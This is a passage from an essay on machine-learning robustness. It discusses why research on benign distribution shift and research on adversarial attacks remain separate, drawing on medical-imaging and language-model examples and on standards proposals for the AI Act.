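Freiesleben and Grote consider three explanations for why robustness research is so fragmented. The first is that people need robustness for different purposes, as in their examples of a self-driving car and an epidemic forecast. The second is that "robustness" is a vague label for phenomena with nothing in common. The third is that more precise concepts, such as generalisation or uncertainty, could replace it. They accept the first and reject the other two, because their own definition covers both attacks and benign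 shifts and isn't equivalent to any of the proposed replacements.

Different purposes explain why an epidemiologist might ignore attacks, but a car manufacturer needs protection against both attackers and unfamiliar weather. Researchers who work on car vision could still specialise in only one of these problems, so the separation must have other causes too.

The two fields study different objects. Much of the work on external validity concerns average treatment effects, while research on adversarial attacks needs a model or some other procedure that turns inputs into outputs.

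Researchers also test for the two problems differently, as Li and colleagues describe in their 2023 survey of language-processing models. For benign shifts between types of text, researchers collect existing documents, such as film reviews and restaurant reviews, and measure ordinary accuracy. For attacks, they usually generate altered text automatically with the help of the model under test, then report how often the attack succeeds and how many queries it needs. The difference is greater in medicine, because a researcher may need agreements with several hospitals to validate a model but can attack a public one without them.

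Career incentives may widen the gap. Freiesleben and Grote suggest, without pursuing the point, that researchers who want to publish at major machine-learning conferences do better with a narrow applied problem than with a general theory. They also found no entry for robustness in the indexes of three influential machine-learning textbooks, so students may first encounter it in specialised papers. The career explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it against publication or hiring records.

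### What specialisation gains and costs

There are good reasons to keep some work on generalisability and adversarial robustness separate. Sampling patients and searching for attacks take different skills, and few people are expert in both. Publishing the results also carries different risks. A hospital that publishes a model's error rate among older patients helps other hospitals and gives the patients no reason to behave differently. But publishing a working attack before the model is fixed can help attackers.

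Treating generalisability and adversarial robustness separately causes problems when one team's decisions affect another team's results. Suppose a company validates a model at ten hospitals, and its security team then applies adversarial training. The accuracy figures from the ten hospitals were measured on the earlier version, not the one the company now sells. The new version may handle small changes to its inputs better but be less accurate on unfamiliar patients, as some image models became less accurate on new photographs after such training.

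Separate tests can also miss failures that occur only when an attack coincides with a change in conditions, such as an attack on a car's vision system in fog, and specialists can overlook useful findings from the other field. Li and colleagues note that attackers who can see a model's gradient tend to alter the features that the model wrongly relies on. An attack can therefore expose a spurious feature before the model is used on a population where that feature no longer predicts the right answer. In one experiment they describe, researchers took a passage and added a sentence that shared words with the question, and reading-comprehension models tended to take their answer from the added sentence. The attack revealed that the models were matching words instead of understanding the passage, which could cause errors on ordinary text too.

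It therefore makes sense to keep specialised tests but approve their results together. Whoever approves a new version of a model should see that version's own test results, both on new populations and under attack.

### Would a common language help?

Li and colleagues treat attacks, changes between sources of text, and biases in datasets as three forms of distribution shift. A method that helps with one can make a model worse at handling another, and someone who reads only the literature on attacks could easily miss this trade-off.

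However, their scheme treats all three as covariate shift, which assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. This assumption suits a misspelt film review, because the misspellings don't change whether the review is positive or negative, but not the screening test that moved from a specialist clinic to a family practice, which was a case of label shift. The scheme is therefore more useful for comparing language models than as a common framework for medicine or social science.

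Tamponi and colleagues take a more practical approach. For any claim of robustness, they ask which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what?") and which changes the system has to withstand ("robustness to what?"). The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For example, a filter that keeps harmful videos from children should rarely let one through, even if it also blocks some harmless ones, so a robustness test should focus on the harmful videos it misses.

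They illustrate this with two studies that used neural networks to detect disease in medical images. One trained a network to recognise kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested it with six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a network to recognise tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies compared AUROC on the original kind of image with AUROC on the attacked slides or US X-rays.

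Tamponi and colleagues attribute the different tests to different risks, but the researchers' interests may explain them just as much. The kidney study also used training and test images from different sources, so its network faced a possible benign shift as well as attacks. A hospital that uses the tuberculosis network might also need protection against attacks, so the tests in a published study are weak evidence of what a hospital should prepare for.

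A lower score in the tuberculosis test could reflect a different definition of the outcome as well as different patients, as happened when Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model. The Chinese images showed confirmed cases, while the American ones were labelled for features associated with the disease. Asking "Robustness to what?" helps a researcher separate the two changes.

For the AI Act, Tamponi and colleagues suggest general standards with shared principles and terms, more specific standards for fields such as health care, and a public collection of recommended tests that developers can help to update. They argue that general standards alone would leave companies too much room to choose convenient tests. This concern is fair, since a company could call a model robust after testing it on a few images with random noise added. But writing specialised standards for every field would take years,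 and work on the general robustness standard has barely begun. A public collection of tests could be useful sooner, if someone checks the entries and removes outdated attacks.

The two questions also leave out how the changes arise. In the linear model with 1,000 inputs, "robust to changes of up to 0.01 per input" could describe random changes, which barely move the score, or deliberately chosen ones, which can put a patient in the wrong risk group. A common language therefore needs a third question about who or what selects the changes, and whether the choice depends on the model.

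With that addition, a company could describe the hospital model from the first section in two separate statements, without using the word "robust". One would give the error rate at named hospitals, and the other would give the error rate when an attacker with stated knowledge makes stated changes to the records. A doctor, a security engineer and a regulator could each tell what evidence would support each statement.
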